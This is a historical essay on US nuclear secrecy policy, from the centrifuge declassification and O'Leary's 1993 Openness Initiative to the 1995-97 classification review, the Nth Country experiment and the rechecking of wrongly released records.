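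Even so, imposing secrecy late had some use. Governments could not recall published papers, but they could withhold later improvements, which might make the difference between a poor machine and a practical one. Few people knew about these improvements. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. It was harder to keep the technology secret once companies wanted to use it. In 1972 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, by then partners in a uranium business, asked for looser rules. Two years later they declassified some of the technology but still required a lower-level clearance to see it. The United States did much the same in 1978 to reduce the cost of building a plant in Ohio.

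### The slowdown

By the end of 1972, the only programmes with much information still classified were nuclear weapons, the separation of certain isotopes, and naval propulsion. Releases in the first two areas then slowed. The Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001) attributes this to the Cold War, but that cannot be the whole reason, since there were large releases during the Cold War in the 1950s. Releases may also have slowed because the information that was easiest to declassify was already public, and what remained was most closely related to the bomb. Demand for that remaining information was probably growing. According to the Department of Energy's Classification Policy Study, officials had little incentive to release weapons information in the 1950s and 1960s, when the technology seemed to have few uses outside the military. This had begun to change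 by 1970, as advances in fields such as lasers and computers created other uses for the weapons laboratories' knowledge. Industry and universities around the world were also becoming expert in the same subjects, which made decisions about secrecy more complex.

The slowdown applied only to topics. During the 1970s the government declassified more documents than ever, in a review it began in July 1971 after newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. The Commission wanted to make sure it was not keeping papers secret unnecessarily. By the end of 1978, its teams and those of its successors had examined about 2.8 million documents and released just over half.

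The reviewers at Los Alamos worked too fast. In early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents there in 33 days, or some 470 per person per day. Many were technical experts with no training in classification, and some judged papers outside their own subjects. The organisers had also dropped the usual second review. In May 1978 a visitor without clearance found a report containing secret information about weapon design in the open section of the laboratory's library, and a year later the same person found another.

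Government auditors concluded that 6 per cent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. The department estimated an error rate of between 1 and 3 per cent for the whole programme. Even the lowest figure meant that more than 14,000 documents had been wrongly released, and nobody knew which ones. In 1979 the department ordered its staff to treat everything the programme had released as secret again until someone rechecked it. They began with about 36,000 documents whose release had been formally announced. They were to check the other 1.4 million as the need arose, and the work was still unfinished in 1993.

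## The Openness Initiative of the 1990s

In 1990 the Department of Energy still had a secrecy system designed to keep the Soviet Union behind, although the Soviet Union had had hydrogen bombs since the 1950s and was close to collapse. People who lived near American weapons plants wanted to know what the plants had released into their air and water, but the department often could not show them the records because they also contained weapons secrets. According to *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), which the National Research Council wrote at the department's request, intense public interest in this contamination and in the health effects of radiation was a major reason for the reforms that followed.

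Pressure also came from an older scandal, in which researchers had injected 18 people with plutonium in the 1940s. A congressional report had mentioned the injections, but few details were known until late 1993, when the *Albuquerque Tribune* named five people it believed were among the 18 and linked their injections to the Manhattan Project (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure*, 1993).

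Some of the pressure for openness came from inside the Department of Energy. In March 1990 its under secretary ordered a study of whether its classification policy would suit the coming decade. The resulting 1992 Classification Policy Study, written by contractors, drew on interviews with more than 200 people from government, the weapons laboratories, Congress, universities, industry and public interest groups. Many of them thought the department classified far too much, though they disagreed about what it should release. The contractors considered abolishing Restricted Data and publishing even detailed weapon designs, but rejected the idea for several reasons, including the spread of weapons and public safety. They recommended keeping the category, amending the law, and fully reviewing all weapons-related information. They especially expected the review to lead to the release of most facts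 about waste, the existence and size of every nuclear test, and the amounts of nuclear material and weapons the country had made.

They also had reasons for caution. The 1991 Gulf War had led to confirmation that Iraq was trying to build a bomb, and the secrets that mattered against Iraq differed from those that had mattered against Moscow. The National Research Council explained that a sophisticated power had no use for an old American design, but a country or terrorist group with modest skills might find a simple, outdated one the easiest to copy. The end of the Cold War therefore made it more important to protect old designs and less important to hide the size of the American plutonium stock, which would once have interested Soviet war planners but was of little use to a beginner.

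### What O'Leary disclosed

Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Secretary of Energy, launched the Openness Initiative at a press conference on 7 December 1993. She told reporters that the United States had carried out 204 unannounced nuclear tests (O'Leary, 1993, *Openness*). She put the total at 925 and the Los Angeles Times put it at 1,051, so about a fifth of the tests had been secret on either count. She said the Department of Energy had kept them secret to stop the Russians from monitoring them.

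Outside experts had known that there were secret tests but had counted only about 118. Some arms control specialists concluded from this that a complete ban on testing might be hard to verify. The miscount is limited evidence for that, since private researchers did not have a government's instruments and their errors are little guide to what Soviet monitors had detected. But the specialists could now cite an official number in support. The Los Angeles Times reports that 34 of the secret tests released radiation into the atmosphere, while the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993) gives 36.

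O'Leary also disclosed that the country had produced about 89 metric tons of plutonium for weapons between 1945 and 1988, and that 33.5 metric tons were now at the department's sites. She warned that the second figure might rise as workers cleaned up the plants and found more. At Oak Ridge, people already knew that a weapons plant had released roughly 750,000 pounds of mercury into a local stream. The transcript of her remarks gives that figure in tons, evidently by mistake. She added the total amount the plant had used, to give doctors and environmental investigators a baseline. She admitted that the department could not say where else mercury had escaped, because nobody had kept the data.

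Another release, intended for scientists, covered research on inertial confinement fusion, parts of which had stayed secret after the big fusion release of 1958. Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his part in the hydrogen bomb, had written to O'Leary several times asking her to declassify it, and European researchers were already discussing such work openly. She released about 80 per cent of the information and withheld the rest, which she thought might help someone build a weapon. She offered this division as a benchmark for later decisions.

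Except for the material on fusion, hardly any of what O'Leary disclosed was technical. The number of American tests and the amount of mercury in a Tennessee creek are useful to a resident of Oak Ridge but of little use to a foreign engineer. In this respect her disclosures were almost the reverse of the Smyth Report, which emphasized physics.

She also raised the radiation experiments, though she had little new information. About 800 experiments had been done on people, and her staff's early reading of the records suggested that most were acceptable by the standards of their time. She did not extend that judgment to the plutonium injections, which she said had left her "appalled, shocked and deeply saddened". She said that by present standards the patients could not have given informed consent. She withheld the remaining names until the department had spoken to the families, as privacy law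 required.

O'Leary listed what she had not released, which Groves had never done: the stock of highly enriched uranium, the size of the arsenal, and the yearly output of plutonium at each production site. She released some of this information at a second press conference on 27 June 1994. The United States had produced 994 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, compared with the usual outside estimate of about 700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Weapon-Grade Uranium Production Tops Estimates* (1994). O'Leary also described 48 more radiation experiments and gave some figures on the size of the stockpile up to 1961.

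The current number of warheads stayed secret because the Defense Department objected. According to a table that the National Research Council obtained from the Energy Department's declassification office, O'Leary's department could release the history of uranium and plutonium production without asking anyone. But the Defense Department was responsible for information about weapons in active use, and the Energy Department could only agree or refuse. Both departments had to agree to release test yields, and by 1995 they had agreed to release only those from before 1962.

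In *DOE Hears Calls for Openness Loud and Clear*, a Federation of American Scientists newsletter, the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood counted 119 declassification decisions in the June package. By his reckoning, the department had made about as many such decisions in a year or so as in the previous fifty years. This is a rough measure, since a single decision may release anything from one number to thousands of documents. Aftergood thought the figures mattered less than a change in procedure. The department, whose predecessors had kept the 1946 guide secret, published a draft account of what it classified and asked for public comment. The rest of the government made no such change, and Aftergood noted that overall classification had risen that year.

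### The policy review of 1995 to 1997

O'Leary had released what people were asking for most loudly, and the review that the 1992 study had proposed was meant to cover everything else. On 13 February 1995 the under secretary, Charles Curtis, asked Albert Narath, the president of Sandia National Laboratories, to lead the review and finish it in twelve months. Curtis described it as the first top-to-bottom review since the Tolman Committee. The plan in the Department of Energy's *Tasking* (1997) was for some 50 experts, but more than 80 senior people from the department's weapons complex and the Defense Department took part.

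They first met on 16 March 1995, in public, to hear O'Leary and outside speakers. A steering group then wrote interim principles and divided the roughly 50 headquarters guides among seven working groups. Three groups covered the science and design of the weapon itself and the features that make it safe and usable. The others covered weapons production and military use, the production of nuclear materials, military reactors, and the protection of sites and materials. Some subjects went to more than one group so that different people would judge the same secret. The groups did not review the 800 local guides line by line. Changes in headquarters policy would eventually require changes to those guides too, and the department expected the rewriting to take several years.

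The navy's reactor programme was an exception. It was already reviewing its own guide of about 600 topics, so Narath's people conferred with the navy's reviewers and left the decisions to them. The navy's staff proposed declassifying or downgrading 21 items.

The Department of Energy consulted the public while the secret work went on. It had held 28 public meetings after the 1993 announcement, and it held another for the review at Oakland, California, in July 1995. The department's *Stakeholder Input* (1997) sorts 768 comments by subject, though many people made several. The largest group, about 31 per cent, concerned access. People complained of slow answers, blacked-out pages, and the lack of a catalogue of what had become available. Commenters disagreed surprisingly little about weapon design, which most wanted to keep secret. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist at Stanford, asked for "very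 high fences" around the truly sensitive subjects and no restrictions on a large volume of less sensitive material.

The sharpest criticism was of the reviewers. One commenter observed that the team seemed to consist of those with the largest stake in keeping documents secret, and another wrote of the fox guarding the chickens. They had a point, since the 1992 contractors had advised including people with no current ties to the government, and the chairman now ran a weapons laboratory. Narath answered that members needed clearances because the groups had to discuss secrets to decide which to release. That explains why a member of the public could not join, but many university physicists held clearances or could have obtained them. Other commenters thought the department was moving too fast. After the bombings at the World Trade Center and in Oklahoma City, one asked whether it was wise to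 disclose weapons information at all.

The reviewers released a draft for comment on 6 February 1996, close to the original deadline. They dated the final version 15 January 1997. The public edition came out that October with the classified parts removed.

### Which secrets can last

The most useful part of the public edition is a short theory of protectability, which the reviewers took from Quist's work. Protectability is how far, and for how long, secrecy can keep information from people who want it, and it depends on where the information comes from.

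Some information, such as a shipping date for warheads, exists only because people have decided something. Outsiders cannot discover it by experiment or deduce it with certainty, so they have to steal it or hear it from somebody who knows. Its holders can fully protect such a secret as long as they control access to it. These secrets also tend to expire. A launch date, for example, needs no protection after the launch, so officials can often set an end date for the secrecy when they create the information.

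Facts of nature are the same for everyone. If American physicists measure how a metal behaves at very high pressure, physicists elsewhere can make the same measurement and get the same answer. Secrecy can only delay them, and to judge for how long, officials have to estimate the effort others would need and keep up with what they publish. Groves had asked for this estimate in 1945, with his standard of fifteen scientists and one year. The reviewers of the 1990s set no number, perhaps sensibly, because some facts can be kept secret far longer than others. Very few other physicists, for example, can make a measurement that requires a nuclear explosion. The reviewers also thought a sudden breakthrough might be easier to protect than the next step in a steady line of research, presumably because rivals doing the same research would soon reach that step themselves.

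Techniques, such as the features that make a uranium enrichment process practical, fall between the two. A technique that works will keep working, like a fact of nature, but other techniques may achieve the same result, so it is very hard to predict how long rediscovery will take. A well-funded, methodical team may never find the American solution, while a cleverer team may find another at little cost and not need it. The gas centrifuge is an example of the second case, since secrecy about the Manhattan Project's plants could not have stopped Europeans from making it work.

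The reviewers added that a secret can keep some value after it has leaked. Not every adversary will have seen the leak, and those who have may not believe it. An official release would settle their doubts, just as the Smyth Report could confirm spies' reports for Soviet readers. Several advanced countries with the same secret can also slow down other countries if they all keep it, as the four governments hoped to do with the centrifuge.

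The theory has two weaknesses as a guide to practice. It relies on insiders to judge what outsiders can do, and American forecasts of the Soviet bomb had shown how badly insiders could misjudge this. It also addresses only how long a secret can last, not whether anyone should keep it. O'Leary, for example, would have published the current size of the arsenal, even though it is highly protectable.

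### From principles to decisions

For the second problem the reviewers proposed 21 principles, 11 general and 10 for particular subjects. The department's existing policy told officials to balance four aims: defence, peaceful uses, health and environmental information, and commerce. In the report that the Department of Energy published, the reviewers replaced this with one basic requirement, that classification must rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security" and on nothing else. A reviewer who worked from the principles would ask roughly these questions about an item:

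1. Is there a risk to national security that somebody can name and explain? Embarrassment, inefficiency, lawbreaking and commercial rivalry do not count. If there is no such risk, release the item.
2. Would the item materially help someone to acquire or improve a nuclear weapon, make the material for one, commit sabotage, or exploit a weakness in American weapons? Information that Americans consider obsolete may still help a beginner.
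3. Is it basic science that reveals neither weapon design nor the production of material? If so, release it unless there is a compelling reason to think it would significantly help someone gain or enhance a nuclear capability.
4. Does it concern health, safety or the environment? If so, keep it secret only when the security need clearly outweighs the public's need to know.
5. Has it already leaked? If so, that alone is not a reason to release it.

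The rule of May 1945 let Smyth print an item only if it was useful to readers. The reviewers stated that nobody should have to show a benefit to release something, because the government has to justify the secrecy. An idle question about an old reactor would therefore deserve an answer unless someone could name a danger in giving it.

The National Research Council's *Summary of Recommendations* also shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep information classified. The council, whose report reached the reviewers while they were working, used a popular image to call for "high fences around narrow areas", with little or no secrecy elsewhere. It went further than the reviewers by wanting officials to classify an item only if the damage from release outweighed both the public benefit of disclosure and the cost of secrecy. The reviewers explicitly prescribed such weighing only for health,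 safety and the environment. The two tests could give different results for an item with a small but real risk and a large value to public debate, such as the number of warheads awaiting destruction. The council's test could allow its release because of that value, while an official who could explain the risk would already have met the reviewers' main requirement for keeping it classified.

The reviewers also advised officials to "err on the side of protection rather than disclosure" when judging what might be useful to proliferators and terrorists. This is hard to reconcile with the reversed burden of proof. If officials must name a risk but should also resolve doubts in favour of secrecy, much depends on how easily they can imagine a risk, and people who have spent careers guarding weapons information can imagine many. The defence is that officials can release a withheld document later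 but cannot recall one they have released. That argument is good for weapon design but much weaker for a waste inventory, where each year of delay also harms the people living beside the waste.

Reviewers could sometimes avoid the choice by publishing a less exact version of a fact. Sailors who sleep near nuclear warheads receive a small dose of radiation, and a detailed map of the dose might reveal something about the weapon. The existing guides allowed the department to publish a single dose figure for a set distance. If the figure is an upper bound, sailors know the largest dose they could receive at that distance, and a foreign engineer learns very little. The reviewers suggested that where the exact amount of a hazardous material in a weapon was sensitive, the department could similarly publish an upper limit, which is enough to estimate the harm from an accident.

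One of the principles was that "classification may delay, but cannot prevent, acquisition of a first-generation nuclear weapon." Classification can do more against advanced weapons, by making them slower and more expensive to develop. The contractors of 1992 had reached the same view, and added that the main reason more countries had not built bombs was that many of those able to had chosen not to. The reviewers did not consider delay worthless. They regarded even a primitive weapon in the wrong hands as a grave threat, and a few years may be enough for a government to fall or a treaty to take effect. But an official who accepts the principle has to ask how much delay a secret causes, and some of the department's secrets caused none.

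### Sixty-two topics, or seventy-two

The working groups proposed to declassify 62 topics and to protect 137 others more strictly. Neither list is public, and readers of the public edition have only summaries. The Department of Energy's *Summary of Proposed Topics for Declassification* (1997) and *Topics Requiring Greater Protection* (1997) each consist of a title and a notice that the contents are classified. There was little choice but to withhold the lists, since the list of 137 would show anyone seeking secrets which topics were most sensitive, and officials had not yet approved the release of the 62.

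Those summaries show how keeping one secret required keeping others. To hide the number of weapons, the department had hidden the amounts of nuclear material. To hide those amounts, it had hidden production plans, reactor power levels, the flow of materials through its plants, and costs. This created a huge body of secret documents that outsiders needed for any serious discussion of contamination. The reviewers thought the stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium were so far above what the country needed that the figures no longer warranted protection. They would also release information about which materials were used at which sites, whose secrecy had complicated waste disposal, and everything about a discontinued army programme of small power reactors.

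Officials would not release the size of the US stock of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons. Tritium decays by half in about twelve years, and the United States had made none since 1988. If a replacement plant failed, the figure might reveal a shortage. The size of a stockpile could therefore be sensitive for tritium even if it was harmless for plutonium, and only someone who knew the state of both stocks could tell.

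The reviewers also wanted to change the legal definition of Restricted Data, replacing "all data concerning" with "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy concerning". This would have ended the rule, still in force, that such information is born classified. They thought the department's detailed guides had made the automatic rule unnecessary. In exchange, they asked for the power to reclassify topics after releasing them, partly because timid officials would declassify more readily if they could correct a mistake. Reclassification could not retrieve a published document, so it would have protected mainly new or little-noticed information.

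By the end of 2000 the technical proposals had fared much better. In its annual report for that year, the Department of Energy gave the status of 72 recommendations for declassification:

| Status at the end of 2000 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 45 |
| Approved, with revised guides on the way to publication | 18 |
| Still under review by several agencies | 5 |
| Cancelled or removed | 4 |
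| Total | 72 |

So officials had accepted 63 of the 72 items, or nearly nine in ten. The annual report corrects the total of 73 given a year earlier, but does not explain why the total of 72 differs from the 62 topics of 1997. Most likely, officials split some broad topics when writing rules for them, as a reviewer in 1945 could split isotope separation into principles and equipment. But this is a guess, and nobody outside can check it because the original list is classified. The percentages therefore apply to the 72 items the department was tracking, and may not apply to the 62 topics.

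One approval from 2000 illustrates protectability. The department released scientific principles of shielding against X-rays, so long as they revealed no weakness in a particular weapon. It explained that private companies were already advertising this expertise on the internet, which meant that secrecy was no longer delaying anyone.

The government was slower to tighten controls on the information that stayed classified. The reviewers had wanted much stricter protection for the 137 topics, and one option was to raise them to Top Secret. A second group, drawn from several agencies, rejected this as too expensive for the security it would add. In December 2000 the department raised certain key weapons information from Confidential to Secret, and the second group recommended stricter rules on who could see a small part of the rest. Panofsky and others had asked the government to keep fewer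 secrets and protect them better. Four years after the report, it had largely made the cuts in secrecy they wanted but had only begun to improve protection.

### The paper backlog

The initiative's largest practical problem was reviewing the documents. By 1995 the department had declared all information on health, safety and the environment unclassified in principle, but a resident of Oak Ridge might still have to wait for a reviewer to clear a report on mercury before reading it.

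In December 1993 O'Leary had estimated that some 32 million pages needed review. By February 1995 the department estimated its classified holdings at about 280 million pages, including copies. The National Research Council considered even this figure very uncertain, and calculated that reviewing all the pages by the usual methods would take almost 9,000 person-years, with each person reviewing a little over 31,000 pages a year, or about 125 each working day. That pace seems reasonable compared with the rushed review at Los Alamos in 1973, but it made reviewing all the holdings impossible.

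An official also told the council in 1994 that the department was producing more new classified documents than it was releasing old ones. This seems to conflict with the department's later claim that fiscal year 2000 was the seventh year in a row, and so the seventh since fiscal year 1994 began, in which it had released more pages than it classified. The official may have been describing earlier years, or counting documents rather than pages. In fiscal year 2000 the department's reviewers examined about 2.5 million pages. At that rate, the backlog of 280 million pages would take about 110 years to review, though duplicates might shorten the work. By then the staff were also busy rechecking other agencies' records, as Congress had ordered.

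In 1993 people waited an average of 18 months for an answer to a Freedom of Information Act request, and O'Leary hoped to cut the wait to three months within two years. In 2000 the responsible office received 110 requests for classified records and answered 92, so its backlog grew.

The council thought the department's treatment of its staff was part of the problem. A reviewer who released something dangerous had made a permanent and possibly notorious mistake, but would probably never hear again about a harmless report kept secret. The council proposed judging employees partly on openness, and it wanted authors to mark the secret paragraphs of new documents so that later reviewers could separate them quickly. It also reminded the department that secrecy cost nearly $100 million a year directly, by the department's own estimate, and probably several times that in lost work and accountability.

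It rejected releasing old papers in bulk because nobody could be sure what was in them. Instead, it suggested sorting documents by how likely they were to contain secrets, checking the safest ones less thoroughly, and experimenting with artificial intelligence to do the sorting. The department developed a program that searched text for classified information and began testing it at Sandia in October 2000. The trial covered only electronic files such as e-mail because computers still made too many errors reading scanned paper. Most of the documents that had accumulated since the 1940s were presumably on paper.

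## How the release decisions turned out

A reviewer of these papers could err by releasing something that helped a foreign government build a bomb, or by withholding something harmless that residents, doctors or engineers needed. Both mistakes are hard to trace afterwards, because governments with secret weapons programmes seldom disclose their sources, and nobody records the work people would have done if they could have read a withheld report.

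### The Nth Country experiment

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how far a beginner could get towards a bomb using the public literature. American analysts had long asked which country would be the fourth to build one. After France tested a bomb in 1960, they began to worry about an unspecified "Nth country" instead, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation at George Washington University, has published the surviving records of the experiment.

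The laboratory picked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from open sources alone. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The design had to be militarily significant, and a few such weapons had to be enough to change a small nation's standing abroad. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and other unclassified help. A committee supervised them only in writing, because an experienced weapon designer's facial expression could have revealed that they were on the right track. All three needed security clearances, since the law made anything they designed secret as soon as they thought of it.

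The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it took nearly three. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966 and held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then toured government offices with a briefing in the style of a television news programme. They learned whether the design would have worked only after their last presentation at Livermore. By Dobson's account, the weapons designer James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. In an internal State Department memorandum of 1967, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton summed up the result as a workable design by three young physicists working part-time. A country that could match them would still need the bomb material, which the National Security Archive considers the biggest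 barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

The experiment is the closest thing to a real test of the limit Groves set in 1945, when he allowed publication of anything that fifteen scientists could discover within a year. The Livermore physicists worked for about three person-years, a fifth of the fifteen that Groves's limit assumed. By that measure, secrecy no longer gave a basic design much protection. But they took longer than a year, and nobody built their design.

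The three physicists were also unusually able. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They worked inside a weapons laboratory and used unclassified reports from its library. An appendix to their report lists possible security leaks they had noticed at the laboratory and in print, though the government has withheld the details. The experiment also assumed that their imaginary country had a production complex. By a typical estimate, the plant to make the bomb material would have cost $60 million, and it would have needed several hundred workers. However, the experiment may have overstated the time required. Two critics of the design pointed out that the physicists had been drawn to a scientifically appealing problem, while a government might have cared more about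 quick results.

A more serious limit of the experiment as evidence about declassification is that outsiders cannot tell how much the design owed to declassified reports. The physicists thought they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They knew from Hiroshima that a bomb could be built, and they had the literature published since 1945. That literature included ordinary science that no government had ever controlled, as well as whatever American reviewers had released. Outsiders cannot separate the two without the bibliography, which government reviewers have understandably blacked out because it amounts to a reading list for bomb designers.

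### Iraq and the obsolete method

The Iraqi government did use released American material. In June 1991 international inspectors tried to enter a military site near Fallujah. Guards kept them out while dozens of trucks left by a back gate. The inspectors followed the trucks and gave up after warning shots, but they had photographed evidence of a programme to separate uranium isotopes electromagnetically. The Manhattan Project had used this method, among others, at Oak Ridge, and the nuclear powers had long since replaced it with more efficient ones.

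According to an advisory panel to the Secretary of Energy (Meserve, Albright and colleagues, 1997), inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iraq had chosen the method in the early 1980s because it suited inexperienced engineers. Iraqi engineers based their equipment on the American design of the 1940s and tried to improve it, with mixed results. When their changes to certain key components failed, they went back to the American original.

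The United States had declassified the equipment in the 1950s for two reasons, according to the Department of Energy's Classification Policy Study. Officials thought other countries were unlikely to enrich uranium with anything so expensive and inefficient, and Denmark had already built such a machine and described its construction at an open symposium. The officials' prediction turned out to be wrong because American engineers had considered what a country like theirs would choose, while Iraq wanted something its own engineers could build. The second reason still looks sound, because the Danish description would have remained public even if the United States had kept its own equipment secret.

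It is therefore hard to say how much the release helped, and nobody has established how many months it saved. Iraq's return to the American components suggests that it gained practical details as well as the general principle. But the study described Iraq's progress as "largely independent of U.S. classification policy" and noted that the country had received technical help from several sources. Iraq used the American design but might have got about as far without it.

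The study still argued that even small delays could matter, since the 1991 war might have gone very differently if Iraq had already had several working weapons. It recommended releasing supposedly obsolete information only if secrecy could no longer protect it or there was a compelling reason to release it.

They had similar doubts about releasing methods for recovering plutonium from used reactor fuel, a step that followed Eisenhower's campaign for peaceful atomic energy. They said this information was extremely useful to countries seeking weapons, and noted that India had recovered the plutonium for its 1974 test from such fuel. Information was only part of the help India received, since Canada had also provided a reactor and the United States an essential supply for it.

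The best evidence that secrecy sometimes worked comes from France, which took eight years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb. Goldschmidt, the French pioneer who had called the Smyth Report invaluable, wrote that the general idea of the hydrogen bomb, which an American magazine published in 1979, would have saved his country several years if the French had known it in the 1960s. This is only one participant's judgement, and China made the same step in three years, perhaps with Soviet help. The study also cited an estimate that export controls had slowed Pakistan's programme by at least five years. It suggested that controls on materials and equipment might delay a first bomb more effectively than secrecy could.

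### The recheck of public files

In April 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to open most of their secret records automatically after 25 years. The order did not cover Restricted Data, whose secrecy rests on an Act of Congress. But nuclear secrets were scattered through the files of other agencies, whose staff might not recognise them. In 1998 Congress required the Energy Department and the National Archives to draw up a plan to prevent accidental releases. Agencies had to certify that a series of files was highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets, or have trained reviewers read it page by page. A second law in 1999 extended the plan to records that agencies had already declassified. Public files could stay open while the Energy Department checked them.

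Congress had some cause for concern. The Department of Energy's first report listed several entire series of files that agencies had wrongly opened before October 1998. Krusten, a former National Archives employee, quotes a press account of the department's claim that in its first year the programme stopped the release of 22,500 pages containing a smattering of nuclear secrets.

The next result was much less alarming. In February 2000 the Department of Energy (2000) told Congress that it had audited about 52 million pages from other agencies and found secrets on about 40 pages, in 25 documents totalling about 560 pages. The secrets ranged from the cost of nuclear material to features of weapons. Later batches gave very different results. The rates in the table are calculated from the page counts.

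| Source | Pages examined | Secret pages found | Secret pages per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, February 2000 audit | 52 million | About 40 | 0.8 |
| Department of Energy, a further batch | 1.28 million | 574 | 450 |
| Department of Energy, another batch | About 2 million | 94 | 47 |
| Federation of American Scientists, on the November 2005 report | More than 150,000 | 115 | Up to 770 |
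| Department of Energy, 2006 microfilm batch | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3.5 |

The highest rate is about a thousand times the lowest, so a single error rate for declassification makes little sense. The reviews covered different collections, and the first 52 million pages presumably included many with no connection to nuclear weapons. The hurried Los Alamos review of 1973 had a much higher error rate, but it covered the papers of a weapons laboratory. A file's origin is probably a better guide to its risk than any average.

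The audit of 2000 produced a lower rate of inadvertent disclosures than the rate for the microfilm, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) called the microfilm rate the lowest the department had reported since the search began. The 2006 piece is still right that ordinary risk management would accept so few errors, while the department seemed determined to accept none.

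Page counts are also a poor measure of harm. The most common mistake, according to the Federation of American Scientists, was to release the locations of old storage depots for nuclear weapons. These would hardly help anyone build a bomb, but other pages concerned weapon design, and one such page could do more harm than all the depot locations together. The totals also don't show who had read the pages before reviewers removed them, or whether anyone had copied them. The low rate in 2000 means that accidental releases were rare in those files, but the 40 pages may still have been harmful.

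By autumn 2006 reviewers had examined 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million, according to figures that William Burr of the National Security Archive obtained and the Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported. At that average of roughly ten cents a page, the nine secret pages on microfilm cost nearly $29,000 each to find, and the 574 pages in the richer batch cost about $220 each. The department might reasonably have paid either price to recover a weapon design, but it would have found far more secrets for its money by starting with the files most likely to contain them.

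### Taking back a release

The Classification Policy Study called publication "essentially irreversible", and the law made releases of nuclear information even harder to reverse. Cabinet-level officials could reclassify other national security information if doing so would still prevent damage. But the department's lawyers had traditionally held that once it declassified a nuclear topic, it could not classify new information on that topic unless the original decision had reserved that power.

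Officials had reserved no such power when they released the technology of civil reactors and of recovering plutonium from used fuel. According to the study, even a discovery that made plutonium much easier to extract could not be classified, though it would have been of great value to a country seeking a bomb. In 1997, Narath's review group asked Congress for power to reclassify topics. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) mentions a later change in the law that lets officials return Formerly Restricted Data to the stricter category of Restricted Data. The change applies to information that is still secret, but not to topics the government has opened to everyone.

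The department did not need this power for the recheck. If someone opened a page by mistake, a secret fact on it was still secret because nobody had declassified the topic. The department could therefore ask the National Archives to remove the page from public access. In 2006 the public learned how widely agencies had been removing open records. The Information Security Oversight Office, the government's secrecy watchdog, audited every such effort since 1995 at the request of the Archivist of the United States and a group of concerned individuals and organisations. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found ten unrelated efforts.

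Removing a record works best when hardly anyone has seen it. If nobody has requested a memorandum since it reached the archives, it is still secret in practice, and a reviewer loses almost nothing by removing it late. Removing a document that historians have already copied and quoted has the same drawbacks as Groves's cut to the Smyth Report.

Withdrawals also remove harmless material. To secure the nine secret pages, the department removed seven reels of microfilm that also held 2,100 pages with nothing sensitive in them (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006). The nine pages concerned technology of the 1940s and 1950s, and had apparently been released because someone had marked them wrongly. Their age did not make them safe to leave on the shelves, since Iraq had preferred a design from the 1940s to anything newer. But historians who needed the rest of the film lost access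 to it because reviewers had not separated out the secret pages.

### What secrecy cost

The harm done by secrecy is even harder to measure than the harm done by releases. More than thirty of the tests O'Leary disclosed in 1993 had put radiation into the atmosphere, and people living nearby could not have asked a doctor or a court about tests they did not know had happened. This does not establish that anyone fell ill, but for decades nobody outside the government could investigate whether the tests had harmed people's health.

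A lawsuit over Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, shows how secrecy and bad record-keeping made each other worse. The plaintiffs claimed damages for releases of radioactive material and wanted records of nuclear material the plant could not account for. In December 1995 the Department of Energy estimated that it would have to review 11,000 pages. By February its estimate had risen to 670,000 pages, and its contractor had also found 1,500 reels of microfilm. The department increased its declassification staff from 14 to 28 but still could not meet the deadline, and the court held it in contempt.

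The department told the plaintiffs that little of use would remain once its reviewers had removed the secrets. The plaintiffs did not believe this, which is understandable after such estimates. They eventually agreed that the review was largely a waste, but by then it had cost millions of dollars. The panel led by Meserve, which recounts the case, thought such suspicion could damage the department's other work, because the department had to find sites for new plants and move radioactive material through many communities.

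Secrecy only partly explains why investigators had trouble collecting the department's records on human radiation experiments. Most of those records were open, but the department did not know where they were. By the panel's figures, only about 5 per cent of the department's roughly 6.75 billion pages of records were classified.

The panel was also confident that secrecy had slowed research by keeping scientists from one another's results, but it did not measure the effect, and it is difficult to see how anyone could. Spending on secrecy is easier to measure. *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998) cites government auditors who identified over $350 million in direct costs for protecting national security information in 1992, of which $6 million, less than 2 percent, went to declassification.

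The panel worried that too much secrecy could weaken the protection of real secrets, because employees who had to guard trivial information would take the rules less seriously. In 1997, a national commission on secrecy similarly described a system that "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well".

However, at least one of the 1990s releases brought a clear benefit abroad. In December 1994 the department published a full list of American nuclear tests, and O'Leary asked Russia to do the same. In July 1996 the Russian minister for atomic energy gave her the first official list of Soviet tests. In his foreword, he cited the American publication and pointed out how closely his report matched it. The American government received information it had wanted for decades in exchange for releasing information that no longer needed protection.

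### The position in 2025 and 2026

The size of the current arsenal, which O'Leary could not publish in 1994, became public in 2010, when the Defense Department reported 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. Each new total needs its own decision, so publication since then has depended on who was in office. The first Trump administration refused to release the figure for 2018, and the Biden administration resumed publication in 2021. In July 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the weapons, reported 3,748 warheads as of September 2023.

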